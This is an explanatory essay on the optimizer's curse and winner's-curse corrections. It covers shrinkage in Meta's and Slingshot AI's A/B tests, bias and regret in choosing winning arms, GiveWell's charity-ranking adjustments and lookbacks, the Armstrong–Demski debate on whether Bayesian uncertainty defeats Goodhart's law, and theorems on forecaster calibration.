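| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

The hybrid method subtracts less from larger estimates, and the amount it subtracts approaches zero as the estimate grows. Tweedie's formula gives the same pattern when very large effects are fairly common. If the density of estimates, f, falls in proportion to 1/xᵏ, the slope of log f is −k/x, so the formula subtracts ks²/x, which also approaches zero. But if true effects follow a bell curve, a change with an estimate of 3 is worth 1.50 on average, so the hybrid method's figure of 2.14 is too high on average.

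The Meta team's simulations support this. With a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage had no bias among the selected experiments, and no other method could be expected to beat it. It did worse than no correction when the true effects were very heavy-tailed, and it also failed when they averaged well above zero but the prior mean was still zero. The hybrid method did better than no correction in every case.

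In another simulation, the decision to launch depended on two metrics, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis corrected the estimate for only one. If the true effects on the two metrics are correlated, passing the test on clicks is evidence that the change also raises revenue. A correction that ignores this evidence shrinks the revenue estimate too much. The proof that a Bayesian chooser avoids predictable disappointment requires the forecast to use everything that influenced the choice, but this correction leaves out the result on clicks. In this simulation, the hybrid method had less bias than ordinary shrinkage but a larger average squared error.

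A company that tests the same change many times and keeps only the successful tests also discards evidence about the change's true effect. Shrinking each remaining result separately cannot correct for this.

To test the methods on real data, the team used 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, with the same treatment but a new sample the second time. They compared each method's estimate from the first run with the result of the second.

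| Method | Average absolute error (× 1,000) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.280 | 92% |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

The hybrid method cut the error by 21%, and ordinary shrinkage cut it by 12%. The second runs were noisy too, so even a perfect forecast of the true effects would have shown some error, and the improvement in predicting those effects is probably larger. But the uncorrected intervals covered the new results about as often as they should, so selection had not made them much less reliable in these experiments. The average absolute error also doesn't show whether any predictable disappointment remained.

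### A gain of 29.4% that became 13.2%

Zhu and colleagues applied ordinary shrinkage to tests on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. AI agents studied past conversations and proposed changes to the chatbot's prompt, the written instructions that govern its behaviour. In each of eight cycles, the team tested one to three new prompts against the current one for about 48 hours. They excluded any that did worse on safety or flattery, then adopted the one with the largest measured gain in the share of users who returned the next day. In one cycle no candidate beat the current prompt, so they kept it.

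Multiplying the seven measured gains together gives a total improvement of 29.4%. Only two of the seven were convincing on their own.

To correct the total, the team fitted a prior to all 19 candidates, including those that lost. The typical candidate raised retention by 1.02%, and the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, against an average standard error of 3.05. Because the noise exceeded the spread of true effects, the correction was large. The winner of the first cycle had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00, and shrinkage reduced the gain to 1.63%. The winner of the fifth cycle had a smaller measured gain of 5.12%, but shrinkage reduced it only to 2.56% because its standard error was 2.43. The corrected gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

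The team also simulated the selection process under the same prior, measured how much the winners' estimates exceeded their true effects, and subtracted that amount, which gave 11.1%. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the period, but the team doesn't count this as confirmation because the app also changed in other ways.

The corrected total depends heavily on the typical effect of 1.02%. If the prior had the same spread but a mean of zero, as in Meta's method, the total would be about 7.7%. The typical effect is estimated from only 19 noisy candidates, so its standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, and any error in it would affect all seven corrections. The published interval is too narrow because it treats the prior as known. Even so, 29.4% was clearly much too high.

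### Forecasting the winner and finding the best arm

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, argue that the right correction depends on what the experimenter wants to know. They call each version in a test an arm, and define two biases for the winning estimate:

- The selective bias, x(chosen) − v(chosen), compares the estimate with the true value of the chosen arm. This is the disappointment.
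- The global bias, x(chosen) − v(best), compares it with the true value of the best arm.

Subtracting one from the other cancels the estimate and leaves the regret:

[x(chosen) − v(chosen)] − [x(chosen) − v(best)] = v(best) − v(chosen)

The figures that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 appear to have been global biases mislabeled as disappointment. The identity also means that no corrected estimate can be right on average for both the chosen arm's value and the best arm's value unless the experimenter always finds the best arm. An estimate with no selective bias falls short of the best arm's value by the average regret.

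All three quantities have exact formulas for two arms with bell-curve noise. The table gives their values for a test with 50 users per arm, in hundredths of the standard deviation of individual outcomes. The effect size, known as Cohen's d, is the true difference between the arms divided by that standard deviation.

| Effect size | Selective bias | Global bias | Regret | Regret if half the users decide |
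|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 | 7.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.84 | 1.67 | 3.17 | 4.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

When the arms are identical, the forecast is least accurate, but the choice between them doesn't matter. Regret is larger at an effect size of 0.2, where the arms differ enough for a wrong choice to matter but not enough to make wrong choices rare.

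Berman and colleagues compared nine methods in simulated tests with 20 to 100 users, repeating each setting 20,000 times. Two of the corrections, the bootstrap and cross-fitting, did well on bias. The bootstrap draws new samples from the data, measures how far the winner in each sample overshoots, and subtracts the average overshoot. Cross-fitting chooses an arm with one half of the users and estimates its value with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. The table shows which method they recommend for each purpose.

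| Effect size | Least selective bias | Least global bias | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Does not matter |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

They also ran a simulation matched to the testing platform Optimizely, with 5,700 users and between two and ten arms, 82% of which had no effect. Cross-fitting again had the least bias when there were few arms, but Bayesian shrinkage and the bootstrap caught up as the number of arms grew. The uncorrected estimates had the lowest regret with any number of arms.

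So more accurate forecasts of the winner's performance did not lead to better choices. The bootstrap corrects the winner's estimate only after the choice, so its regret is the same as with no correction. Cross-fitting uses half the data for each choice, so it picks the wrong arm more often. When the arms have equal standard errors, shrinkage keeps their order and so doesn't change the choice either.

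Removing the bias can add variance, which can leave a company unable to tell whether a challenger is better than its current, well-tested page. Berman and colleagues therefore also rank the methods by average squared error, which counts both bias and variance. On the simulated Optimizely tests, Bayesian shrinkage had the lowest error with few arms and the bootstrap with more.

### Testing the winner on new users

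A company can avoid modelling the selection by setting some users aside, choosing an arm with the rest, and estimating its value from the users it set aside. The estimate is right on average, as it was for the firm that estimated each project twice. This works because the users set aside experience the chosen arm directly. It can fail when the outcomes have to come from a fitted model, as in refugee placement.

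Splitting the users leaves a smaller sample for both choosing and forecasting. If data from half the users is used to choose an arm and data from the other half to forecast its result, the standard error of each arm's estimate grows by 41% for both tasks. In the example with 50 users per arm and an effect size of 0.2, regret rises by about half, from 3.17 to 4.80.

Alternatively, the company can use all its users to choose a winner and then test the winner again. The choice is as good as before, but the second test needs more users and delays the next experiment. Kohavi and colleagues found that even millions of users per test were too few to measure revenue per user or purchase rates in a practical amount of time, so they settled for metrics such as clicks and items added to the cart. The Meta team considers large-scale replication too expensive to be routine. It also rejects splitting the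 users, because that would require larger experiments and leave room to test fewer ideas.

Shrinkage needs no extra users for each launch, but it assumes that past tests resemble the new ones. A company can check that assumption by repeating a sample of its experiments, as Meta did with its 167 pairs. If launched changes with a corrected gain of 2% average only 1% when repeated, the correction is too weak, and the company can strengthen it for later tests.

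## Charity rankings: correcting estimates of unequal reliability

The versions in a website test usually have equally noisy results, so shrinking them doesn't change their order. Charity evaluators compare programmes whose evidence varies much more in reliability. Many randomised trials support giving out bed nets against malaria, while the main case for treating children for parasitic worms rests on follow-ups to a single study. Ranking by raw estimates favours programmes with weak evidence, and correcting the estimates can change which programme gets the money.

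### Why speculative programmes come first

In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman recommends an introduction to the subject by the blogger titotal, who simulates a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. Fifteen are well studied and fifteen are speculative, but the true effects in both groups follow the same bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for the well-studied programmes and 200 for the speculative ones.

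In 10,000 simulated rankings, a speculative programme came first 93% of the time. In about 70% of the rankings, the evaluator chose the worse of the top-rated well-studied programme and the top-rated speculative one.

The difference in noise is enough to explain this. Estimates for speculative programmes have a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or 224, compared with √(100² + 50²), or 112, for the well-studied ones. The highest of 15 draws from a bell curve averages 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the speculative finalist's estimate is on average twice its rival's. The shrinkage formula multiplies a well-studied programme's estimate by 1/(1 + 50²/100²), or 0.8, but a speculative one's by only 1/(1 + 200²/100²), or 0.2.

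| Finalist | Average estimate | Fraction kept | Average corrected estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied | 194 | 0.8 | 155 | 155 |
| Speculative | 388 | 0.2 | 78 | 78 |

The speculative finalist's estimated benefit is twice that of the well-studied one, but its actual benefit is only half as large. When the evaluator ranks by corrected estimates, a well-studied programme comes first about 90% of the time, and the evaluator chooses the better finalist 75% of the time. The correction raises the average benefit from about 90 lives per million dollars to nearly 160. Ignoring the speculative programmes would raise it to 155.

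In this model, a speculative programme needs an estimate four times as high as a well-studied one to rank equally with it. The size of that penalty depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between programmes. If the true effects of speculative programmes had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, the formula would keep 0.8 of their estimates too, and the speculative finalist would be worth about 620 lives on average. A donor who backs risky projects in the hope of a rare, enormous success is in effect assuming this kind of wider spread. Checking that assumption requires evidence about the projects, because the spread is an input to the formula.

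Correction also can't replace missing evidence. If all 30 programmes were speculative, the one with the highest estimate would save 91 lives per million dollars on average, with or without shrinkage. If research reduced the errors from 200 to 50, the programme with the highest estimate would save 183. A donor with $100 million could therefore spend half of it on research and still save as many lives with the rest.

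### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, directs donations to the programmes it expects to do the most good per dollar. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticised rankings by raw estimates in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was responding to people who multiplied rough guesses, called the result unbiased, and supported whichever charity had the highest figure. This method gives a well-supported estimate no more weight than a rough guess. It would require someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit to let the child drown if they wildly guessed that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

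Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. Applied to the restaurants, this rule gives

- new restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97
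- older restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = 4.70

The rule is a form of shrinkage in which the number of reviews determines how much of the original score remains. Karnofsky proposed the bell-curve version for charities, with a prior for how much good an action typically does and an error for each estimate.

He also applied it to a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens some astronomically large harm if refused. Even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to justify paying. Suppose that the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that the stranger's claim puts the value of paying at X, and that this figure is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is then

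X / (1 + X²)

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so more extravagant claims count for less. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of multiplying a suspicious estimate by some small number. Even after a 99.99% discount, a claim of one million is worth 100.

The philosopher Toby Ord, replying for the charity adviser Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates should move towards a prior, and move further when the evidence is weak. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for the mugging case. A bell curve makes very large effects so rare that error is always the better explanation of a very large claim, and a prior that made them less rare would discount such claims less. Ord also pointed out that Karnofsky's argument is compatible with maximising expected value, since it shows only that a raw estimate is not an expected value.

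### Where the prior comes from

BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers, but nobody has measured an equivalent average for charities. Karnofsky notes that it isn't even clear whether the right average for a deworming charity is that of other deworming charities, of health charities or of all charitable spending.

The choice makes a large difference. David Barry, a commenter on the essay, started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for about $100. He assumed that a charity with this figure is at the edge of the top 5%, and calculated the cost per life saved for a typical charity of this kind.

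| Range covered by the middle 95% of charities | Typical cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | $260 |
| 100-fold | $670 |
| 1,000-fold | $1,700 |
| 10,000-fold | $4,500 |

Barry suspected that GiveWell believed in roughly the widest range and Giving What We Can in the narrowest. If so, the two organizations could read the same published figure and disagree 17-fold about what to expect from a charity they had not yet examined.

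Karnofsky concluded that a formal calculation is seldom reasonable. He thought his intuition drew on far more experience than he could list and justify, so a prior built only from what he could write down might be less accurate. He admitted that intuition can also be an excuse to believe what one wants, and he hoped open discussion would correct for this. A month later, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described the explicit Bayesian solution as "rather straightforward".

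Christian Smith, who had been the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, disagreed with both positions. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), published on his website Coverage Critic, he accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on its past estimates and their outcomes. But few charitable programmes have had their impact rigorously measured, and some causes are entirely new. Smith objects to filling the gap with a guess, such as treating every possibility as equally likely, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

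Smith worries that people will trust guesses too much once they enter a formula. He imagines asking several atheists how probable it is that an all-powerful god exists. One might say 10%, another 1% and another 0.001%, and none could explain why their figure wasn't half or twice as large. All three answers mean "unlikely" in conversation, but multiplying them by a large benefit gives results that differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Smith calls the Bayesian proposal, which needs a prior that nobody has, a "wrong-way reduction". He takes the term from the writer David Chapman, who uses it for a simple solution that turns a hard problem into a harder one.

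Smith's objection also applies to Karnofsky's informal version. If Karnofsky could describe his prior, he could do the calculation, and if he can't, Smith sees no reason to call the result Bayesian. Smith considers it ordinary critical thinking, and he thinks the label suggests a general mathematical method that doesn't exist. In the forum debate on *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, he clarified that he wanted people to be more reluctant to put numbers on uncertain things, not to stop entirely.

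### How much a rough prior can do

The simulation can test this objection by showing how wrong the evaluator can be and still choose well. Suppose the evaluator doesn't know that the speculative estimates have errors of 200. If they assume 150, they keep 31% of the speculative finalist's estimate, or about 119 lives on average, and the well-studied finalist still usually wins with 155. If they assume 100, they keep half, or 194, and usually make the wrong choice again. The two finalists' corrected estimates are equal on average at an assumed error of about 122. So a rough figure may be enough to rank the programmes correctly, but the forecast of 119 lives is still 50% too high.

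A rough figure for the errors helps less when the evaluator is also unsure how much the programmes' true effects vary. In the simulation, changing that spread from 100 to 400 lives reversed the right choice, and an evaluator can't work out the spread from raw estimates alone. A company running website tests can work it out because it can measure the size of the errors from its user data. A charity evaluator has standard errors for the trials it uses, but not for its guesses about whether a result will hold in another country or whether someone else would have funded the programme.

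Errors are also correlated between programmes, but usually within groups rather than across the whole ranking. If an evaluator overestimates how many children die of malaria in a region, every malaria programme there rises relative to water treatment or cash transfers. Correcting each estimate as if its error were independent would shrink the differences between malaria programmes too much, since the shared error does not affect those differences, and might leave the whole group ranked too high.

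These problems are not a reason to replace the numbers with judgement, because judgements contain errors too. A donor who supports whichever cause seems most impressive will tend to pick one that they have overrated. Smith concedes that the curse can arise without a formal model, but adds that the risk may be lower when someone considers an option from several perspectives. This follows from the shrinkage formula if the perspectives have independent errors. Averaging four independent views of a speculative programme, each with an error of 200, reduces the error to 100 and raises the fraction worth keeping from 0.2 to 0.5. Four views that rely on the same study would bring little improvement. Karnofsky also gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

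### Correcting the inputs

GiveWell has settled on numerical corrections chosen by judgement. The debate revived in 2022, when GiveWell held a contest for critiques of its research. Noah Haber, a joint winner, argued that GiveWell was favouring programmes with lucky estimates because it did not model uncertainty explicitly. GiveWell said at the time that his essay might change how it accounts for uncertainty in general. Tanae Rao, who co-wrote the entry *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* (2022), proposed that GiveWell put a range on every input so that it could make explicit Bayesian corrections.

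GiveWell researcher Adam Salisbury published the organisation's main reply in December 2023. In its models, GiveWell multiplies the size of a problem by a programme's effect, divides by the programme's cost, and expresses the result as a multiple of what the same money would achieve as direct cash transfers. Salisbury argues that GiveWell already guards against the optimizer's curse by adjusting the inputs to this calculation.

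The largest adjustment he describes is for deworming. A long-running trial found that people dewormed as children earned 10% more as adults. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, which it calls a replicability adjustment, leaving 1.3%. No other study has reproduced the result, and it seems too large given the modest effects on things that might explain it, such as years of schooling. GiveWell keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, and it barely adjusts the results for seasonal malaria medicine because several good trials agree.

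These factors scale down estimates, as the 0.8 and 0.2 do in the simulation. If a typical programme of this kind had no effect on income, the formula would give 0.13 when the study's error was about 2.6 times as large as the real differences between programmes. GiveWell did not derive the number this way. Salisbury defends the informal method, arguing that formal distributions would also be subjective, take a lot of time, and make the spreadsheets harder for outsiders to check. He also thinks people have better intuitions about a plausible rise in income than about a plausible cost-effectiveness figure for a whole programme.

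Salisbury admits that GiveWell has sometimes forgotten to be sceptical. To estimate how far mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide weakens bed nets, it averaged the laboratory tests from each country, but in many countries the share of mosquitoes killed ranged from 0% to 100% between tests. The resulting adjustment was 59% for Chad and 14% for neighbouring Nigeria, so GiveWell may have sent too little money to Chad. In another case, its figures implied that a rotavirus vaccine could address 2% of deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi, although a trial in India had found that the vaccine reduced severe stomach illness by 54%. One remedy he suggests for the insecticide data is to move each country's figure towards the regional average, which is shrinkage with neighbouring countries as the prior.

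### Correcting twice

Haber proposed simulating the full range of possible results for each programme and ranking programmes by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. Salisbury replies that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, because GiveWell has already lowered their inputs.

A calculation with the simulated finalists supports him but also shows a separate problem with the proposal. The 20th percentile of a bell curve is 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

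| Finalist | Average raw estimate | 20th percentile around it | Average corrected estimate | 20th percentile around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied | 194 | 152 | 155 | 118 |
| Speculative | 388 | 220 | 78 | 2 |

The percentile rule isn't strict enough for raw estimates, since the speculative finalist still comes first, but it is much too strict for corrected ones, treating a programme that saves 78 lives on average as almost worthless. Shrinking the corrected estimate again would also undervalue the programme, reducing 78 to 16. Once an estimate is calibrated, any further correction based on its size makes it worse. GiveWell could instead remove its adjustments and shrink only the final figure. Salisbury considers this possible in principle, but he thinks mistakes in individual inputs would be harder to notice.

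His defence depends on the adjustments being right on average, given everything GiveWell knows. The adjustments are judgements, so some will be too mild and others too harsh. A programme with too mild an adjustment is more likely to receive a grant, so a smaller version of the curse remains. Salisbury acknowledges that GiveWell cannot tell whether the factor of 0.13 is too high or too low, because nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income.

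### What happened to past estimates

Since 2025, GiveWell has published "lookbacks", which compare its original estimate for a grant with a new one made a few years later. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers two programmes in Nigeria. New Incentives pays parents small sums to have their children vaccinated, and Helen Keller Intl supports vitamin A distribution. GiveWell followed it in September 2025 with a *Lookback* on a grant of about $65 million to Evidence Action for chlorine dispensers at water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi.

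| Programme | Deaths averted, first estimate | Deaths averted, later estimate | Multiple of cash transfers, first estimate | Multiple of cash transfers, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives | 4,300 | 7,900 | 11 | 25 |
| Helen Keller Intl | 2,200 | 450 | 24 | 2 to 11 |
| Chlorine dispensers | 9,000 | 7,600 | 7 | 5 |

The totals are close, at 15,500 deaths before and 15,950 after, but only because large errors cancelled. New Incentives cost about $20 per child instead of the expected $40. In the states Helen Keller Intl had entered, vitamin A deficiency was rarer than GiveWell had believed, and more children were already getting supplements.

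GiveWell later commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, which found fewer than 2 million people using the dispensers instead of the expected 5 million. It estimated that a renewed grant there would be worth only twice as much as cash transfers, below its threshold of eight times, and decided not to renew. This shortfall brings the combined result of the three grants below the original forecast.

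Shrinkage is not designed to correct this kind of error. Evidence Action's own staff measured chlorine by comparing a test result with a colour wheel, and they tended to interview households that were more likely to use the dispensers. GiveWell believes that five or six such biases together roughly tripled the apparent number of users. Random errors would have partly cancelled, but these all raised the estimate. GiveWell's 2022 model discounted for overreported use by only 10%. The surveys that uncovered the problem cost a little over $900,000, about 1.4% of the grant.

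Other reviews were more favourable. GiveWell found that a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds iron to flour, was about twice as cost-effective as projected. The programme reached more people than expected and spent much less than its budget, according to GiveWell's *May 2026 updates* (2026). In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell staff reported that a bed net campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo and a pneumonia programme in Tanzania had done about as well as estimated.

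Of these six grants, two did about twice as well as expected, two came close to expectations and two did much worse. Calibrated but very noisy estimates could produce this pattern, and so could moderately overoptimistic ones. Six grants are too few to distinguish these explanations, especially as GiveWell did not choose them at random. The first two it chose were large or important grants whose results could inform upcoming decisions.

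The later estimates are also uncertain. GiveWell corrected its first lookbacks within two weeks, after finding that it had understated the deaths averted by New Incentives by roughly half. According to GiveWell's footnotes to “Our Largest Grant To Date”, mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a bed net campaign, close to the model's maximum of about 14%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3.

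Most lookbacks recheck costs, the number of people reached and the rate of disease, but they usually keep the original figure for how well the treatment works. The New Incentives review, for instance, relies on an older trial of the programme, so an error in that trial would affect the original estimate and the review's equally. Adjustments like the one for deworming therefore remain largely untested.

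Lookbacks also cover only programmes that received money. Alex Cohen, who leads the team behind them, recalled in the webinar that New Incentives was close to GiveWell's funding threshold when GiveWell first considered it. If its estimate had been slightly lower, GiveWell might have rejected one of its best programmes, and no lookback would have revealed the mistake.

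## The dispute over whether Bayesian uncertainty is enough

GiveWell's adjustments are right on average only if its sense of what programmes usually achieve is right, and it has few ways to check this. Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski, who study how an AI system could pursue human goals that nobody can state exactly, disagreed over a similar difficulty. Armstrong argued that an AI which represents all its uncertainty about those goals as probabilities no longer has a Goodhart problem. Demski had made a similar claim about the regressional form but withdrew it in 2019. His reasons relate to an older argument among statisticians over whether a Bayesian can count on being calibrated.

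### The claim and its retraction

In *Robust Delegation* (2018), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant said regressional Goodhart seems the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" A Bayes estimate removes the predictable disappointment. It sometimes improves the choice too, but not necessarily, since it uses the same information as the raw estimate. In their example, true values have a spread of 1 around zero, and every estimate is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. Someone who picks the highest of three raw estimates usually gets one that is 10 too high, even if another option is worth more. The chosen option is worth 0.42 on average, and its estimate is on average 7.5 too high. Using Bayes' rule, the chooser can identify almost every error and pick the best of the three, which is worth 0.85 on average, the same as the chooser's average estimate.

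Armstrong's argument in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) is about goals. He imagines an AI with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 things that people might value. It knows five that they do value, and it knows that they value 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Returns diminish, with spending on one thing raising it from 0 to the square root of the amount spent, so spending 200 raises it to about 14. The figures below follow from that rule and ignore the fact that some of the things in his example cost 40 times as much to improve.

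| What the AI maximises | Each of the 5 known things | Each of the 1,000 uncertain things | Average of the 105 that people value | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known things | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 |
| Expected lowest of all 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The AI never learns which 100 things people value. It does better in the last two rows because its goal takes its ignorance into account.

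The AI's uncertainty is accurate here, since people do value exactly 100 of the 1,000. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) covers a case where the uncertainty is inaccurate. A robot loses a point for every turn it takes to reach a goal, and there are objects in its way. Its designers say that people care about one object in six and that crushing one people care about loses the robot another 10 points. The robot picks a nine-turn route over two objects, expecting a score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or −12.3. But if people actually care about one object in three, that route averages −15.7, so the robot's estimate is predictably 3.3 points too high.

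Armstrong responds that the robot should learn from how its designers revise their figures. They start at one in twelve, move to one in nine after the robot has crushed too many objects, then to one in six, and stop there. A robot that has learned how their revisions fall short can go straight to one in three and risk only one object. Armstrong concludes that if humans account for all their uncertainty well, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

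He had doubts about the "all", because the AI would need a model large enough to include kinds of uncertainty that nobody has thought of yet. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked what would happen if the designers wrongly gave some terrible kind of computation a value of zero, with no uncertainty. Bayes' rule can't revise a probability of zero. Armstrong replied that this part of his proposal was still underdeveloped, and that his main point was that Goodhart can be defeated in certain circumstances.

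Demski responded in June 2019 with *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, which says that Bayes' rule doesn't fully beat even the regressional form. The disagreement is about what "predictable" means. A Bayes estimate cannot be predictably too high according to the reasoner's own prior, and the proof for a correct prior establishes only that. But if the prior is wrong, a record of estimates and results may show that the estimates are repeatedly too high. Demski therefore makes calibration a separate requirement and judges it by actual results, not by what the prior implies. He also wrote that he would probably edit *Robust Delegation*. Its current text warns that Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute and that trusting them makes sense only under a realizability assumption.

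### When none of the hypotheses is right

Realizability means that one of the hypotheses a reasoner considers is exactly true. Evidence only moves a Bayesian's probability between the hypotheses already being considered, so it can't correct a prior that leaves out the true one.

Suppose a forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that it rains on 25% of days or on 75%, in a place where it rains at random on half of them. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each dry day divides them by three. After 100 days, the numbers of rainy and dry days typically differ by about eight, which puts the odds at more than 6,000 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. The forecaster is therefore almost certain of one hypothesis nearly all the time, but keeps switching between the two forever. When they forecast about 75%, it rains half the time. Anyone tallying the results would soon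 lower those forecasts to 50%, but neither of the forecaster's hypotheses would justify the change.

Demski doubts that a broader prior, which gives some weight to everything plausible, is enough of a fix when an AI searches hard for the best plan. Suppose that the true goal has a weight of 0.4 and a set of mistaken goals shares the other 0.6. A plan that scores 1 on every mistaken goal and 0 on the true one has an expected score of 0.6, so it beats a plan that scores 0.55 on every goal, even though it is worthless. In general, the true goal is guaranteed to affect the choice only if its weight is above one half. Demski expects real cases to be milder, since goals that fit the same evidence about people will mostly agree.

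If 0.4 is an accurate probability, though, the first plan is the better gamble, and nobody is predictably disappointed. The example is troubling only if 0.4 is a rough figure meaning "plausible". Demski thinks any prior that people could build into a machine would be similarly rough, because the machine is a small part of the world and the world is much more complicated than any distribution the machine can hold.

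### Dawid's theorem

The statistician A. P. Dawid had met the same problem in 1982, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. He considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, which means that no set of bets they consider fair would guarantee them a loss.

Dawid proves that, for certain endless series of days, the forecaster must believe with probability one that the share of rainy days will approach the average forecast for those days. This holds for any series picked using only what the forecaster knows before each day's weather, such as the days with a forecast close to 30%.

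1. Given everything the forecaster knows, the outcome minus the forecast averages zero by their own probabilities.
2. The selection uses nothing beyond that knowledge, so the errors on the selected days also average zero, like the winnings in a fair game.
3. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and errors on different days are uncorrelated. The average error over n selected days therefore has a variance of at most about 1/(4n), which shrinks to nothing.

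The theorem also covers quantities other than rain, such as the value of an option, as long as their variance is bounded. The selected cases can be the options the forecaster chose, so a coherent Bayesian who always learns the results expects no average disappointment in the long run.

Dawid thought this was a problem for coherence. The certainty comes from the forecaster's own prior, so no record of failure can reduce it. Suppose a forecaster finds that 80% of daily high temperatures were above their median forecasts. By their own probabilities this was almost impossible, yet they have no coherent way to correct the next forecast for it, because that forecast already takes the whole record into account. In practice, Dawid wrote, people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a medical diagnosis program, and change or replace them when they fail. He called this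 process "intrinsically incoherent" and admitted that it was not guaranteed to do better.

If the forecaster's model includes the true process (realizability), the forecasts will be calibrated in fact and not just in the forecaster's opinion. A false model can also pass a simple test of calibration. A forecaster who treats days as independent and forecasts the share of rainy days so far will usually be calibrated overall, even where rain tends to follow rain. But if half of all days are rainy, and 80% of the days after a rainy one, the forecasts for days after a rainy one are 30 points too low. Someone who acts only on some of the forecasts may therefore be relying on miscalibrated ones, even if the forecasts are calibrated overall.

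Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, did not dispute the theorem. He pointed out that a complete prior would have to specify in advance how a person would respond to every possible record and every future discovery, and that no human could write one down. This makes the theorem less paradoxical, but it also means the theorem doesn't describe anyone's actual forecasts.

### No prior works everywhere

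Dawid had left open whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happened. David Oakes (1985) ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. For any prior, the chance of rain could depend on the forecast in a way that ensures the two never match. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 points higher than the forecast. If the forecast is more than 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%.

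Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so Oakes's construction shows only that every prior is miscalibrated on some sequence. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, proves that each forecaster is miscalibrated on most sequences, in a topological sense of "most". But what holds for most sequences in this sense need not be likely. Most sequences of coin flips, in the same sense, have no long-run share of heads, although a fair coin is certain to produce a sequence whose share of heads approaches half. How worrying Belot's result is depends on how much of the world resembles the sequences on which a given prior fails, which topology can't tell us.

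### Calibration on any sequence

Oakes's construction works because the forecast is known before the weather is decided. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can be calibrated on every sequence. Their later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof.

1. Treat forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. The forecaster may use only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and an opponent decides the weather. The forecaster's loss is the calibration score, the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained after it, weighted by how often the forecaster used it.
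2. Suppose that the opponent has to announce a strategy first, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted forecast. If there are enough days, this keeps the expected loss to 1/k or less.
3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who can do this against every announced strategy also has a single randomised strategy that does it without any announcement.

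The method works without realizability, provided that the forecaster learns the outcome of every forecast, the opponent can't see the day's random draw in advance, and the run of days is long. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra later extended the guarantee to any countable list of rules for picking out days, including every rule a computer program could apply. A forecaster using that version would eventually correct the forecasts for days after rain.

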